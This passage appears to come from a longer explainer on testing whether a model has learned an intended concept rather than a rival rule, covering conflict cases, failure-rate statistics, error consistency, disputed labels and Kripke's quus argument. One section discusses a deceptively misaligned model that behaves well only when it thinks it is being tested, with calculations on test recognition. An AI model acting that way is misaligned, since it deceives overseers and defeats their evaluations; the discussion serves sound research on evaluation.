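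Diversification could also help engineers test a model they already have. They could train a second model to fit the same labels but disagree with the first on other inputs, then ask people to label the inputs on which the two differ. These inputs would serve as conflict cases, and nobody would have to think of the rival rule beforehand. The first model would fail the test if people's labels matched the second model's, while labels matching the first model's would rule out only one more rival.

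### What no failures in 300 cases means

Suppose a model gets all 300 conflict cases in a test right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 for p = 1 per cent. So with 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the limit after n cases without a failure is roughly 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million cases, all classified correctly.

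The calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from a single source, and its conclusion applies only to further cases from that source. If the 300 cases consist of ten kinds with thirty examples each, and the model gets each kind either entirely right or entirely wrong, the effective sample size is only ten. The model could then fail on as many as 26 per cent of kinds.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, which means they can show a mismatch with the intended rule but can't confirm a match. Experts choose the edits, so the edits are not a random sample of the inputs the model will meet later. A random sample from real use supports a positive claim about that use, but it may contain very few conflict cases. It also doesn't cover a machine like Hibbard's, which would choose its own cases by searching for whatever its recogniser accepted.

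### Comparing mistakes

When a model does make mistakes, they can be informative. Two classifiers with 90 per cent accuracy might fail on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this by *error consistency*:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of inputs that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), for accuracies p₁ and p₂. If both are 90 per cent accurate, c_exp is 0.82. κ is then 1 if they get exactly the same inputs wrong, and −0.11 if they never get the same input wrong.

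On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ was 0.331 between people, 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50, and 0.711 between the ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks' mistakes matched each other much more closely than either network's matched people's. The flaws in those images weaken the comparison with people, but they don't explain why such different networks made so many of the same mistakes.

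The gap has since narrowed. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes, which have no texture. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people, and four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were about as consistent with people as people were with one another. The other 30 were less consistent, typically reaching 78 per cent of that level. On the distorted pictures in *LAION-C* (2025), models' consistency with people was between 0.15 and 0.45.

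Low error consistency (κ) doesn't always mean that a model and a person use different concepts, partly because nobody intends the model to copy people's mistakes. The highest possible κ also depends on the two accuracies, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) also discusses. For a network that gets 54 per cent right and a person who gets 75 per cent right, κ can't exceed 0.56.

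*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people on 960 questions about pictures. On one question about a small detail, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly, but at most two in five people did under any viewing condition, probably because they could not make out the detail on a screen of fixed size. The comparison also depends on how people view the pictures. Models that process the picture separately from the question tended to make the same mistakes as people who saw it for 80 milliseconds, while the mistakes of models that process both together were more like those of people who looked for as long as they wanted.

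Error consistency is more useful for raising doubts about whether a model has adopted the intended concept than for settling them. If a model is as accurate as people but fails on different inputs, it's worth finding out what those inputs share. Similar mistakes are weaker evidence that the model uses the same concept as people, because some inputs are hard to classify under almost any rule.

### When people haven't settled the answer

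All these tests need correct labels, and people don't always agree on them. Kang and colleagues put each question to about six people, who all gave the same answer to only 21.6 per cent of questions after a glimpse. When people read the question first and took their time, they all agreed on 44.8 per cent. Since agreement rose so much with better viewing, a lot of the disagreement must come from misperception and guessing, which a longer or closer look could reduce.

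Testing a model against intended labels won't help when the concept itself is unsettled. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts shift as the world changes. Life support shifted the concept of a living person, as in Yudkowsky's example of Terri Schiavo. The people who supplied the original labels may have had no view about such a case, in which case there is no intended label to test against. A tester could still check whether the model flags the case as unusual and asks about it. Training several models to disagree might also help, since a case they classify differently may be one that people need to think about.

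People can also agree and be wrong. A model trained on their labels may have learned to predict what people would say instead of what is true. These two rules differ only where people are mistaken, so testers may mislabel the cases that would tell the rules apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training fits two substantially different goals, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in new situations. Testers can partly get round the labelling problem by building cases where they know the answer but an ordinary labeller wouldn't, such as a program with a well-hidden bug.

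### When the model recognises the test

A test also cannot distinguish two rules if the model can detect that it is being tested and one of the rules depends on whether it is. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes a deceptively misaligned model that behaves well only under observation, but adds that models can misgeneralise without deception.

Suppose the rival rule is "avoid harm only when someone may be checking", and a model with this rule does harm in 60 per cent of the situations it classifies as real. Let q be the probability that it classifies a given test as real. It passes a test with probability 1 − 0.6q, while a model with the intended rule always passes. The table gives the likelihood ratio after 100 passes, assuming the tests are independent.

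| Chance that the model takes a test to be real | Likelihood ratio after 100 passes |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | About 490 |
| 1 per cent | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 |

One convincing test is therefore much stronger evidence than many obvious ones. Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test helps estimate q, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Training a model on the tests it failed may not help, because it may only change which of the policies described by Barzdukas and colleagues the model expresses.

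In the worst case, no convincing test exists until the model is in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations *distinguishing levels* when the intended goal and its rival require different behaviour. Its method can work even if nobody knows the rival goal in advance, but the agent must be able to train in those levels with a correct reward. If no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, the paper says, engineers may need other assumptions.

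### Does any finite test single out a rule?

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke gave an argument that seems to make every such test hopeless. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so they should have answered 5. All their past answers fit both rules. If they recall an instruction such as "count the two heaps together", the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Goodman used grue to raise this problem for predictions about the world, while Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that someone meant one rule and not the other.

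One reply is that people mean whatever rule matches the answers they would give if asked. Kripke objected that people can't answer questions about numbers too long to take in, and that they would get some sums wrong. A list of the answers someone would give doesn't show which ones are mistakes. Another reply, based on Lewis's natural properties, is that "plus" means addition unless something rules it out, because addition is more natural than quus.

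In the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein, no fact about a person in isolation settles whether they mean addition, but a community accepts that they do as long as their answers agree with its own often enough. John McDowell replied that the paradox depends on the false assumption that understanding a rule always requires interpreting it. He read Wittgenstein as saying that people trained in a practice can grasp a rule without interpreting it.

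For a trained network, the first reply works better than it does for people. The weights determine the network's output for every input it can take, apart from any deliberate randomness, so there is a fact about which function it computes. Anyone who suspects that it computes quus instead of plus can test it on 68 + 57. Kripke's point about mistakes still applies, because we can't tell from the function alone whether a network that gets 98.5 per cent of sums right is adding badly or following another rule perfectly. Engineers can usually leave that question open. They need to know which inputs the network gets wrong, how often those inputs will occur and how much harm the errors would do.

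The sceptic also gives no reason to expect quus. Networks have a bias towards simple rules, and a rule that changes arbitrarily at 57 would be strange to learn. Colour and shape, by contrast, are both plausible before any test. The argument does show that a finite test can't rule out every rival, so anyone who claims that a model has the intended concept should specify the rivals and the range of inputs the claim covers.

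### From weak to strong evidence

In this list, each grade adds to the ones before it.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High accuracy on held-out data | Rules that often fail on ordinary inputs | The model uses any shortcut that works on the training source |
| 2. A probe finds the intended feature, or the model explains the concept correctly | The model lacks the information (if the probe or the questions have good controls) | The model doesn't use the feature when it classifies or acts |
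| 3. Correct answers to one kind of conflict case | The named shortcut, for cases of that kind | The model learned an exception, or follows a third rule |
| 4. Consistent answers to many kinds, including contrast sets by people who had not seen the model's answers | Most rules that depend on features the edits leave alone | The model uses a cue that nobody varied |
| 5. Correct answers where models trained to disagree give different labels, and internal interventions that correctly predict behaviour on new conflict cases | Rivals that nobody had named, as far as the search reached | The search missed a rival, or the model behaves differently outside tests |
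| 6. No failures in a large random sample of real use, or of tests the model can't tell from it, with enough conflict cases of each important kind | Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test, and failure rates above the calculated limit | The model fails when its use changes, when it can search for exceptions, or where people haven't settled the concept |
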